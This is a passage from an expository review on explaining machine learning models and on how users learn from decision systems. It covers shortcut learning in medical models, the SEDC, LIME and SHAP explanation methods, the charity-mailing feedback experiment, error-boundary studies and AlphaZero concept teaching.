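*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

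Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because the hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A doctor who relied on the prediction and sent them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

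Held-back cases can't reveal this kind of error, because the asthma patients among them received intensive care too. The model's predictions were accurate only for patients whom doctors treated as before, and would have been wrong if doctors had followed its advice. Zech and colleagues point to a similar danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many show the chest tube used to treat the condition, so a network may learn to detect the tube. In an emergency department, it could then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

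### Conditions that change after training

A model that fits its domain when developers finish it may not fit a year later. Borrowers who repaid reliably in a boom may default in a recession, and the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients at hospitals that used software to warn of sepsis.

Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran from March 2020 to January 2022. Performance therefore fell even within one institution, but because the two periods overlap, the fall can't be attributed to the passage of time alone. The first result may also have been partly due to a lucky split between training and test cases. The researchers examined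 that possibility by re-splitting the first set in 200 different ways, and they also tried retraining the model on the newer images.

### How SEDC finds the words behind a decision

An outside test can show that a model is wrong without showing developers what to repair. Martens and Provost wrote an algorithm called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification) that finds which words produced a particular decision. Let *C*(*D*) be the class that the model gives to document *D*. An explanation is a set *E* of words from the document that meets two conditions:

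1. *C*(*D* without *E*) ≠ *C*(*D*), so removing all the words in *E* changes the class.
2. Removing only some of the words in *E* leaves the class unchanged, so the set is minimal.

An invented classifier shows how the search works. It flags a page as adult content if its score is positive. Every page starts at −1.0. The classifier adds 0.9 if "adult" appears, 0.6 for "enter" and 0.4 for "fiction", and subtracts 0.2 for "weather". A page with all four words scores 0.7, so the classifier flags it.

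SEDC first removes each word on its own and recalculates the score. Any word whose removal changes the class is a complete explanation. The rest go on a list of partial explanations. SEDC then takes the partial explanation that has moved the score furthest towards a change of class and extends it by one more word, trying each remaining word in turn. It skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found, since it couldn't be minimal. These steps repeat up to a set limit, 30 rounds in the published version.

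| Words removed | Score | What SEDC does |
|---|---|---|
| "adult" | −0.2 | Records an explanation |
| "enter" | 0.1 | Keeps it as the best partial explanation |
| "fiction" | 0.3 | Keeps it on the list |
| "weather" | 0.9 | Keeps it on the list |
| "enter", "adult" | not calculated | Skips it, because "adult" is already an explanation |
| "enter", "fiction" | −0.3 | Records an explanation |
| "enter", "weather" | 0.3 | Keeps it on the list |

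The decision therefore has two minimal explanations, "adult" alone and "enter" with "fiction", and both are true. A customer shown only the first might think the page would be fine without the word "adult", and one shown only the second might not realize that "adult" mattered. A faithful explanation of this kind can leave out other sufficient reasons for the same decision.

Checking every combination of words is impractical for a long page, because 100 different words form more than 10<sup>30</sup> sets. SEDC takes a shortcut through the search, but for a linear model like this one, its first explanation is still always as short as possible. Suppose SEDC has to remove the *k* words with the largest contributions. Removing the top *k* − 1 wasn't enough, and any other *k* − 1 words contribute at most as much, so no shorter explanation can exist.

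There is no such guarantee for nonlinear models, because the effect of removing one word may depend on which others remain. Martens and Provost tried an additional search that replaced groups of words with smaller groups. It shortened fewer than 1 percent of the explanations, each by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation.

### What the explanations of web pages revealed

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content. The vocabulary contained 73,730 words. A linear model classified 96.2 percent of the test pages correctly, and a nonlinear one 93.3 percent.

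Explanations of the whole model were of little use. A decision tree built to imitate it had 327 nodes and agreed with it on only 87 percent of pages. Listing the words with the highest weights didn't help much either. Explaining even half of the decisions took more than 2,000 words, and the list would have needed more than 10,000 to include "xxx". Single decisions were easier to explain. With a limit of 30 words, SEDC explained 84 percent of the linear model's decisions, using an average of 15 words and about three seconds for each. It took almost three minutes per decision for the nonlinear model, mainly because that model was slow to run.

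Some of the explanations exposed mistakes in the ground-truth labels. Human labellers had marked one page as harmless, but the model had flagged it. To reverse the model's decision, SEDC had to remove about 35 words, including "porn", "nudity", "hardcore" and "explicit". The label was almost certainly wrong. This casts some doubt on the accuracy figures, because Martens and Provost calculated them from labels of the same quality.

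Other explanations exposed mistakes in the model. It had flagged one page because of the words "searches" and "airline", and another because of seven words that included "investments", "index" and "fund". To trace the second mistake, Martens and Provost looked up the most similar training page. It shared 44 of the flagged page's 57 words and carried the label "adult", but it covered a variety of topics and was probably a list of links to other websites. This gave the developers a specific page to investigate. The labellers may have made an error, or the page may have contained adult images, which a text-based model couldn't detect.

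The model also missed 46 adult pages. For each one, SEDC could show which innocent-looking words had outweighed the others. "Blog", "policy" and "found" appeared most often, and on one page the words were "watch" and "bikini". Martens and Provost take oddities like these as signs of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training set. Ranking words by their statistical association with adult content produced even stranger results, with fragments of computer code such as "primarykey" and "sessionid" at the top.

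An overall accuracy of 96.2 percent reveals none of these problems. The study shows that explanations can help developers find faults, but it does not show how much fixing them would improve the model, because Martens and Provost did not correct the labels, retrain the model and measure the result.

### How LIME and SHAP calculate attributions

LIME and SHAP instead estimate how much each word on the same page contributed to its score. Here, LIME makes its altered copies by removing random words from the page. It then fits a linear formula to the copies' scores, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. Since the invented classifier is linear, LIME would recover its weights: 0.9 for "adult", 0.6 for "enter", 0.4 for "fiction" and −0.2 for "weather". With a neural network, the formula only approximates the model's behaviour near this page, and another batch of random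 copies may produce different attributions.

SHAP imagines the words joining an empty page one at a time. It credits each word with the change it causes on arrival, and averages over all the orders in which the words could arrive. If *v* is the model's output for a given set of words, the attribution for word *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier words and *i*) − *v*(earlier words)]

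Let *v* be 1 when the classifier flags the page and 0 when it doesn't. The classifier flags the page only if "adult" appears together with "enter" or "fiction". Without "adult", "enter" and "fiction" together bring the score to exactly zero, which isn't positive. "Weather" never changes the outcome, so its attribution is 0. The other three words can be added in six orders. Adding "adult" triggers the flag in four of them, "enter" in one and "fiction" in one, so their attributions are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

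These numbers rank the words but don't show which combinations would reverse the decision. Martens and Provost point out that the long lists such methods produce for real pages have the same drawback. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of words. Twenty words can be arranged in more than two billion billion orders, so software usually examines a sample of them, and two runs may give different results. Martens and Provost cite an earlier method based on the same idea that took hours to handle about 200 variables.

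SHAP also needs a definition of a missing input. Deleting a word from a text is easy, but a loan application can't lack an income, so the software has to fill in values from other applicants. The attributions depend on which applicants it uses. DeGrave and colleagues faced the same choice with their saliency maps, which compared each X-ray with a set of reference images. They repeated the calculation with references from another dataset and obtained similar maps.

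### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In a well-known demonstration of LIME, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such examples suggest that a developer can find shortcuts by looking through explanations, but the people who present the examples generally already know what the shortcut is.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a model reveal a shortcut that the developer doesn't know about. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The hand models estimated bone age, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. Their other shortcuts were stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to images from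 other classes changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time. For their normal models, the figure was below 10 percent.

The models' explanations were compared on a similarity scale where 1 means that two images are identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's attributions scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, when compared with a perfect explanation that highlights only the tag. The methods could therefore confirm a visible shortcut. But the attributions of a normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison, so a developer might wrongly conclude that a sound model uses a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

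On images without the tag, the faulty and normal models' attributions had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, though, a score below 0.4 means that two images look only weakly alike, so the two models' explanations did differ for three of the methods. But a developer has no normal model to compare the faulty one with, and a slightly unusual map doesn't reveal what is wrong.

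Their experiment with 200 people supports this reading. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged a classifier of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With any of three types of explanation, it fell to 3, which suggests some unease but not rejection. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only one type of explanation, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as a tag or stripes, so it works only if somebody thinks of the right concept to test.

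*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. It proposes measuring how well the explanations of faulty models can be distinguished from those of sound ones. By that measure, explanations often contain a good deal of information about a hidden shortcut, but in a form that people usually can't see. The two papers are therefore compatible on the practical point that a person looking through explanations is likely to miss an unsuspected shortcut, although software given examples of faulty and sound models might detect it.

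The chest X-ray studies fit this pattern. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps successfully, but they were already suspicious of how developers had assembled the data, and they confirmed each suspicion by altering images. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly separate emergency patients from ward patients. They noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the X-rays themselves, that the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed.

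### Training on corrected explanations

Once somebody has found a shortcut, they can try to train it out of the model. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + *λ* × Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* (∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*)²

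Here ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* is how much the model's output *f* responds to a small change in input *x<sub>i</sub>*. The marker *a<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for inputs the person has ruled out and 0 for all others, and *λ* sets the weight of the correction relative to accuracy on the training data. For the hospital tag, the person would mark the corner of the image where it appears.

Schramowski and colleagues applied this approach to plant disease in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (2020). Their network recognised diseased sugar beet leaves partly from the background around the leaf. Plant scientists reviewed its explanations and marked the background as irrelevant, and the retrained network relied more on the leaf. Developers can also change the data instead of the training procedure, by adding copies of an image in which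 the irrelevant part varies but the label stays the same. In *Finding and fixing spurious patterns with explanations* (2021), Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar combined this kind of added data with a method for finding the suspicious patterns.

These corrections help only where the user is right. Suppose a reviewer of the invented classifier decides that "enter" is a harmless word and has its weight reduced from 0.6 to 0. If the other weights stay the same, the score of a page with "adult" and "enter" falls from 0.5 to −0.1, and the classifier lets the page through. But "enter", like "welcome", often comes from the age checks that Martens and Provost noticed on adult sites, so the reviewer would have mistaken a real pattern for a shortcut and removed it.

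A justified correction may also be incomplete. Penalising attention to the metal tokens in Zech's X-rays would leave dozens of other regions from which a network could identify the hospital. Likewise, if developers deleted asthma from the pneumonia data, a network might learn much of the same pattern from related data such as medications or a history of wheezing. Caruana and colleagues preferred to keep asthma in a model simple enough for doctors to see its effect on the risk score and change it. The doctors must then supply a better figure, which they can't estimate from the records because so few asthma patients went without intensive care.

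Khani and Liang showed in *Removing spurious features can hurt accuracy and affect groups disproportionately* (2020) that even completely and correctly removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy. A model that can no longer use one feature gives more weight to the remaining ones, which may be less reliable for some groups than for others.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues studied models that used patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts for predicting disease. Correcting the shortcuts made the models fairer on data similar to their training data, but the corrected models that did best on that data were not reliably the best at other hospitals. A developer who corrects a shortcut therefore has to test the new model again on data from other hospitals.

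## Laboratory experiments on how people learn from a decision system

Developers can correct a learned model by retraining it, but a user's mental model is harder to correct, and the correction is harder to verify, because nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Laboratory experiments make this easier because researchers can set the system's model and the domain conditions in advance and hold them constant, so that only the user's beliefs can change.

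### The charity-mailing experiment

Kayande and colleagues tested their three-gap framework by asking business students to decide which past donors a charity should write to. The researchers invented 200,000 donors and described each by four factors: how recently they had given, how often, how much, and their age. They also invented the rule that determined who would give again. With every factor scaled from 0 to 1, a donor's attractiveness was

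*X* = 20 × recency + 40 × frequency + 10 × amount + 30 × age

and the probability of a donation was

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>5 − *X*/20</sup>)

A letter cost $2 and a donation brought in $20, so a letter was worth sending if *p* was above 10 percent, that is, if *X* was above about 56.

A donor who scores 1 on recency and frequency and 0.5 on amount and age has an *X* of 20 + 40 + 5 + 15 = 80 and a *p* of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The charity can expect to gain about $3.38 from sending this donor a letter. A user who gives frequency a weight of 10 instead of 40 would estimate an *X* of 50 and a *p* of about 0.08. The user would then expect the letter to lose 48 cents and skip a good donor.

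Each student rated 20 donors from 0 to 100, and the researchers used regression to infer the weights that best reproduced those ratings. They treated these weights as the student's mental model, and software applied them to the whole database to decide who would receive a letter. The method works only if the factors vary separately. If the frequent donors had all been old, the researchers could not have distinguished a student who cared about frequency from one who cared about age, so they shuffled the donors' characteristics until the factors were nearly uncorrelated.

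The analysis covers 72 of the 81 students who took part, leaving out nine whose first ratings fitted no clear set of weights. Each student rated the same 20 donors in ten practice rounds, and after each round the system predicted how much the campaign would raise. One group saw only this prediction, such as $76,654. A second group also saw the highest amount possible, such as $99,934. A third group saw corrections instead, for example that they were greatly overestimating the importance of frequency. The fourth group saw both the highest amount and the corrections. All the students then rated the same donors again for money, and finally rated 20 new donors without the system.

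The researchers measured how far a student's weights were from the true ones with the formula

*D* = √( Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* (*b<sub>j</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*)² )

where *b<sub>j</sub>* is the student's weight for factor *j*, *β<sub>j</sub>* is the true weight and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the factor's true importance. If importance is expressed as a share, *w* is 0.4 for frequency, and the user who gives frequency 10 instead of 40 has a *D* of about 19. Raising that weight to 30 would bring *D* down to about 6.3.

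Lasting learning is the fall in *D* between the first practice round and the new donors, which would be about 12.6 for this user. Kayande and colleagues call it "deep learning", by which they mean a change of mind that lasts after the feedback stops, not the neural-network technique. Transient learning is the accuracy a student showed with the familiar donors and then lost with the new ones.

| Feedback in addition to the prediction | Lasting learning | Transient learning | Average result, familiar donors | Average result, new donors |
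|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 4.52 | $76,328 | $61,583 |
| Highest possible amount | 5.34 | 4.97 | $77,860 | $62,301 |
| Corrections | 5.40 | 6.33 | $84,226 | $62,778 |
| Both | 12.45 | 2.41 | $85,118 | $76,402 |

Students who saw only corrections did almost as well on the familiar donors as those who saw both kinds of feedback, but on new donors the corrections-only group lost nearly all of its advantage. If the experiment had tested only familiar donors, corrections would have seemed sufficient.

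Kayande and colleagues had predicted this from earlier research on feedback. They argued that people change their minds permanently when they both make an effort and know what to change. The students' questionnaire answers fit that account. On five-point scales, seeing the highest possible amount raised reported effort by 0.29 points. Corrections raised students' sense of guidance by 0.88 points but lowered reported effort by 0.23, perhaps because students could follow them without thinking about donors.

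The result for a single kind of feedback is less clear. The working paper reports lasting learning of 5.34 and 5.40, which was statistically different from zero only in a one-tailed test, while the abstract of the 2009 article by Kayande and colleagues says that either kind alone had "little effect". The earnings are more consistent with the later wording, since those two groups earned barely more from new donors than the group with no extra feedback. The figures are rough in any case, because each group had only 16 to 20 students. According to ESSEC's *Using Feedback to Build Trust*, a summary from a co-author's business school, the published study also included actual marketing managers at charities.

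Students who had learned more also thought better of the system. Each point of lasting learning went with a rise of 0.045 on a five-point scale of willingness to recommend it, so the difference between the first and last groups in the table corresponds to about half a point. Neither transient learning nor the amount of money a student earned made a difference. This is the main experimental support for the idea that a user–model gap keeps people from valuing good systems, but it is indirect because the researchers randomized the feedback but not the learning, and no student had to decide whether to buy or keep using the system.

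Such ratings may not reflect how much a system improves people's work. Rotterdam School of Management (2014) describes two experiments on software that helps people think up ideas or design marketing campaigns. Users did not rate the software more highly when it improved their work, and some ratings fell as performance rose. But they liked it better when it helped them finish sooner.

The researchers gave the system the true weights, so this experiment met the framework's assumption of a good model. Chance affected which donors gave, but a student whose mental model moved closer to the system's also moved closer to the truth. If the system had given frequency a weight of 10, the same feedback might have taught students a lasting mistake.

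Kayande and colleagues also expect people outside the laboratory to hold stronger prior beliefs. A manager with twenty years of experience with mailings may resist a correction that a student accepts. But Kayande and colleagues cite an encouraging case from the timber industry. Foremen used a simulator to cut virtual tree stems by their old instructions and saw the financial result. They then cut the same stems again, using new instructions or patterns of their own. The foremen readily adopted the new instructions, which they could follow without knowing the algorithm behind them.

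### Ways of measuring a mental model

Inferring weights from ratings avoids asking people to describe their own thinking, which they often do badly. But it assumes that their thinking has the form of the equation. A manager who cares about recency only when the last gift was large has no single weight for recency, so this kind of regression would miss the rule. Kayande and colleagues list this as a limitation.

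The method also measures beliefs about donors. Studies of explanations more often measure what people believe about the system, by having them either describe it or predict its next output. These two measures can give different results, as Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) found in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, a study of 69 people who had never taken an AI course.

The participants watched two programs play tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Before each move by one of the programs, they predicted the move and gave a reason. Afterwards, they looked for flaws in the program's reasoning. Half of them used the original explanations, which charted the program's score for every square. The other half used a version that the developers had redesigned to suit people who solve problems in different ways. Its additions included a game log and a list of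 the five best moves.

The program's creator decided what counted as understanding it. Participants gained 15 points for observing that the program ignored its opponent's moves, gained 2 for noticing that it chose squares with high scores, and lost 15 for suggesting that it was learning. Participants who used the redesigned explanations averaged 129 points, while the others averaged 109. However, those who used the redesigned explanations did not predict the program's moves any better than the others, and seem to have predicted them worse.

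The evidence for the gain in points is fragile, because the result only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a one-tailed test, and participants scored again each time they repeated an idea, which favours people who write more. Still, the two measures capture different abilities. A loan officer may correctly say that the credit system ignores the reasons for a missed payment, yet be unable to guess what it will recommend for the next applicant. Researchers who report "better understanding" therefore have to specify which ability they measured.

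### Complete explanations and simple models

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied how much an explanation should contain. They called an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, which is close to faithfulness, and complete if it covers everything the system does. They gave 17 people different explanations of a music recommender and then examined how each person thought the recommender chose songs.

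Completeness helped most, as people with the fullest explanations formed the most accurate mental models and also found the explanations more worth the effort of reading. Very unsound explanations, simplified as they often are in commercial products, took more mental effort and lost people's trust. The study had 17 participants spread over several versions, so its results suggest these relationships but are weak evidence of their size.

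In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran a series of large experiments in which participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimate for a new apartment.

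The two results are compatible because Kulesza and colleagues changed the explanation of a given system, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed the model too. A complete explanation of eight weights is longer than one of two weights and gives people more to combine in their heads. If a simple model predicts nearly as well as a complex one, a developer can offer an explanation that is complete and still easy to understand.

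However, understanding the apartment model better did not improve people's estimates. Participants who could see its weights followed its good predictions no more closely than the others did, and were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) had participants train a classifier to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The software showed the words behind each decision and how much each one counted. Participants could change those weights directly and see how the classifications changed. They understood the classifier 52 percent better than people who could only label more messages, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

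In this design, users adjust the system through the same explanation that shows how it works. A user who thinks that "goalie" should count for more can raise its weight and see the effect immediately. The students in Kayande's study learned in a similar way, by trying new ratings over ten rounds, but they could change only their own weights, while the people sorting messages could change the system's. Letting users change the system suits a task in which they know the right answers, as most people do when sorting messages about hockey and baseball.

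### Selective belief change

The students in the charity experiment learned exactly which of their weights were wrong. Explanations of machine learning models rarely provide this information. A feature attribution shows the system's weights, and readers have to notice for themselves where their beliefs differ.

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied how people use explanations of AI predictions. Some participants made decisions alone, some saw an AI system's predictions, and some saw the predictions with feature attributions. In the first study, members of the public played an investment game in which they decided whether to entrust money to another person. In the second, property professionals estimated the listing prices of German apartments. Participants' decisions affected their pay in both studies.

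The explanations changed both which information people attended to while they had the system's help and how they understood the task. But people tended to revise their beliefs only where the explanation agreed with what they already thought, so misconceptions could persist after an explanation, and even grow.

Suppose the true weights of missed payments and time in the job are 40 and 20, and the credit system has learned both correctly. A loan officer believes they are 50 and 5. The explanations regularly list a missed payment as a strong reason for refusal, so the officer feels confirmed and raises that weight to 55. They also list a short time in the job, but the officer dismisses this and keeps that weight at 5. The officer's total error has grown from 25 to 30, although the system was right and its explanations were faithful. The arithmetic of the gaps, in which a user who adopts a better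 model must improve, does not apply to selective belief change, because the user adopts only the parts that they like.

*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review, describes the same contrast as one between maintaining and building a mental model. People maintain a model when they uphold or strengthen their existing beliefs, and build one when new or contradictory information makes them restructure the model they have. A designer who wants users to build a model may need to state the contradiction openly, as the charity system did. That could be why the charity students changed weights they had got wrong, but they also had money at stake, ten rounds of practice and perhaps no great attachment to their views about donors, which may also have contributed.

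Bauer and colleagues found that the new beliefs also carried over to related decisions made without the system. In the charity experiment, such transfer counted as a success, since a student who applied the right weights to new donors had learned something. Transfer becomes a risk when the beliefs are wrong or apply only in a different setting. If a loan officer concludes from a credit system's explanations that people from a certain district are unreliable, the officer may carry that opinion into hiring or a conversation with a neighbour, where no developer will test it.

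### First impressions

A user who works with a system also forms an impression of how often it is right. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that this impression can depend on the order in which the system's right and wrong answers appear, as well as on how many of each there are.

Their participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from what they took to be an image classifier. Of the labels, 19 were correct and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. A highlighted area on each photograph explained the label, though in reality an entomologist had drawn it. The researchers analysed data from 111 people. Some had at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

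Among the people with training, the order of correct and wrong labels affected trust. Those who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as mistakes appeared. Those who saw wrong labels first began with low trust and barely raised it, even during a final run of correct labels. Only 8 of the 27 in this group described any increase in trust, while 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout. One had noticed that the labels improved but thought the early misidentifications "too scandalous" to forgive. The order also changed the trained participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy, although everyone had seen the same 40 labels.

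Novices gave high trust ratings and overestimated the system's accuracy in either order. They couldn't recognise the errors, so they formed no first impression of them.

Nourani and colleagues describe the trained people who saw correct labels first as adjusting well, and those who saw wrong labels first as failing to adjust. The second group's distrust may have been reasonable, though, because the classifier got 21 out of 40 labels wrong and they had just watched it fail 21 times in a row. Real systems mix successes and failures, so the effect in use is probably smaller. The experiment does establish that two equally knowledgeable people can see the same evidence in a different order and form different views of a system.

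*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, describes a later experiment from the same group. Users who saw the system's strengths first made more errors because they relied on it too readily, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Hamid and colleagues add that the users who saw strengths first ended up with the more accurate mental model of the system. They presumably made more errors despite understanding it better because a good opinion of a system's abilities discourages checking.

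As one remedy, Nourani and colleagues suggest starting with an introduction that includes both correct and incorrect outputs. For novices, the introduction would have to point out and explain the errors. For example, a bank could take new loan officers through a sample of past recommendations for which it already knows whether the borrower repaid.

### Learning when a system errs

Knowing a system's overall accuracy is of limited help to a user deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation. The user also needs some idea of which cases the system gets wrong. The line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong is called its error boundary.

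Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used an online game to study how people learn when an AI system is likely to be wrong. Crowdworkers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system named Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself. The only thing workers could learn was when to trust Marvin, whose mistakes followed a rule such as "wrong about every blue square".

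Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. A worker could also pay for a perfect answer, which cancelled the reward and so earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would expect to break even:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

A worker who discovered the rule could pay for the answers on blue squares and accept Marvin's on all the other objects, earning $3.20 per 100 objects. In a fuller account of this work, Bansal and colleagues report that people learned the boundary more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin's errors always followed it.

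### Why a better system can make the team worse

The knowledge that makes a user effective can become a liability when the developer replaces the model. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent, but all the new errors fall on objects that the worker has learned to trust. The worker still accepts 80 objects in every 100, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong. The earnings drop from $3.20 to

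65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20

A newcomer who knew nothing about the system and accepted all 100 recommendations would make $1.00. For a while, the experienced worker does worse than this newcomer, and worse than before the system improved.

This is an extreme case, but Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in the game. Workers played 150 rounds, and after the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For one group, the update only removed errors, and earnings improved. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced a new kind of error, and the workers then earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. They had to unlearn the old boundary of Marvin's errors and discover a new one, and each mistake cost them 16 cents.

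Software engineers call an update backward compatible if it still works with older programs. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to the user's expectations and define a compatibility score for a new model:

*C* = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right

A *C* of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. To test ordinary training, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times. For credit risk, the second logistic regression ranked borrowers better, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.72, but *C* was only 0.66, so it misjudged about a third of the cases that the first model had judged correctly. For deaths in hospital, *C* was 0.40 with logistic regression and 0.76 with a neural network. A jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is larger than most real updates, so these scores probably exaggerate the usual disruption.

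The cause is that standard training takes no account of earlier models. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

training loss = prediction error + *λ* × prediction error on cases that the old model got right

A larger *λ* penalizes new errors more heavily. The penalty ignores cases that the old model got wrong, so the new model can still correct them. In the tests, developers could gain a good deal of compatibility without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but further gains made the model less accurate.

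Because of that trade-off, a bank may have to choose between a model that fits the domain better and one that fits its officers' expectations. The second makes sense if the officers have learned the old boundary well and nobody can retrain them. The bank has less reason to give up accuracy if it can tell them what has changed, perhaps by listing the kinds of application that the new system handles badly.

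### When users fail to learn the errors

Marvin's mistakes depended on colour and shape, which any player could see. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a more realistic task in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online project in which volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The answers help Alzheimer's researchers.

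The players first judged clips on their own and then worked with a simulated assistant. Every group's assistant was right 75 percent of the time, but the types of errors differed by group. One version made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels. Another recognised 95 percent of flowing vessels but only 55 percent of stalled ones, and a third did the reverse. Each player saw 40 clips with the assistant's advice and the correct answer, then 40 with only the advice. In the second and third versions, nine of the ten errors in each set of 40 were on the same type of vessel.

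Most players didn't notice when their assistant got one kind of vessel wrong more often. Of the 33 who had such an assistant and answered the question, only nine identified the kind, and 21 thought the errors were evenly divided. Among all players, 72 percent disagreed that they knew what types of errors their assistant made, or were unsure.

The results probably differ from those with Marvin for several reasons. Blue squares are easy to spot, whereas a player who finds a clip hard may be unsure what they are looking at. Marvin was also wrong about every blue square, while the lopsided assistants were still right about more than half of the vessels they handled worst. And the workers in Marvin's game had nothing else to learn, while the Stall Catchers players were busy judging blood vessels. Bansal's results show that people can learn a clean error boundary when their pay depends on it, but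 not that they will learn an irregular one while working on difficult cases.

The assistant still raised players' average accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. The version that raised too many false alarms about stalls especially helped players of middling ability, whose accuracy rose from 70 to 80 percent. Six of these eight players beat the assistant's own 75 percent, compared with 2 of 12 who had the balanced version. On their own, players recognised 75 percent of flowing vessels but only 57 percent of stalled ones. The extra stall warnings made up for what they tended to miss, and they could often see when a warning was wrong. Several described rewatching a clip after the assistant reported a stall.

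These players used the system well despite having misunderstood its errors, because they knew something about blood vessels. The groups are small, and the three versions did not differ significantly across all players. But the result suggests that developers need not always teach users a system's error boundary, and can sometimes design the system to make errors that users are good at catching.

Players also rated the assistant lower when they saw the correct answers. On a five-point scale, they gave it 2.45 after the clips with answers and 3.32 after the clips without. Its accuracy was the same in both cases, but its mistakes were less visible without the answers. A loan officer who never learns what happened to refused applicants is in a similar position.

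### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In most of these experiments, the designers already knew everything the system could teach. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took on the harder task of finding chess ideas that the program AlphaZero had discovered and people had not, and teaching them to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human.

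Schut and colleagues first had to find concepts that have no name. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the AlphaZero network's internal activity. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another, and calculated the direction that best separated the network's activity along the higher-rated line from its activity along the lower-rated one.

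Many directions found this way are useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. To test whether a concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

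Four top grandmasters then each tried to find the best moves in positions built around the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and finally they attempted new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the final round than in the first. They received only examples, with no verbal explanation of any concept. Some of the positions required moves that conflict with conventional chess principles.

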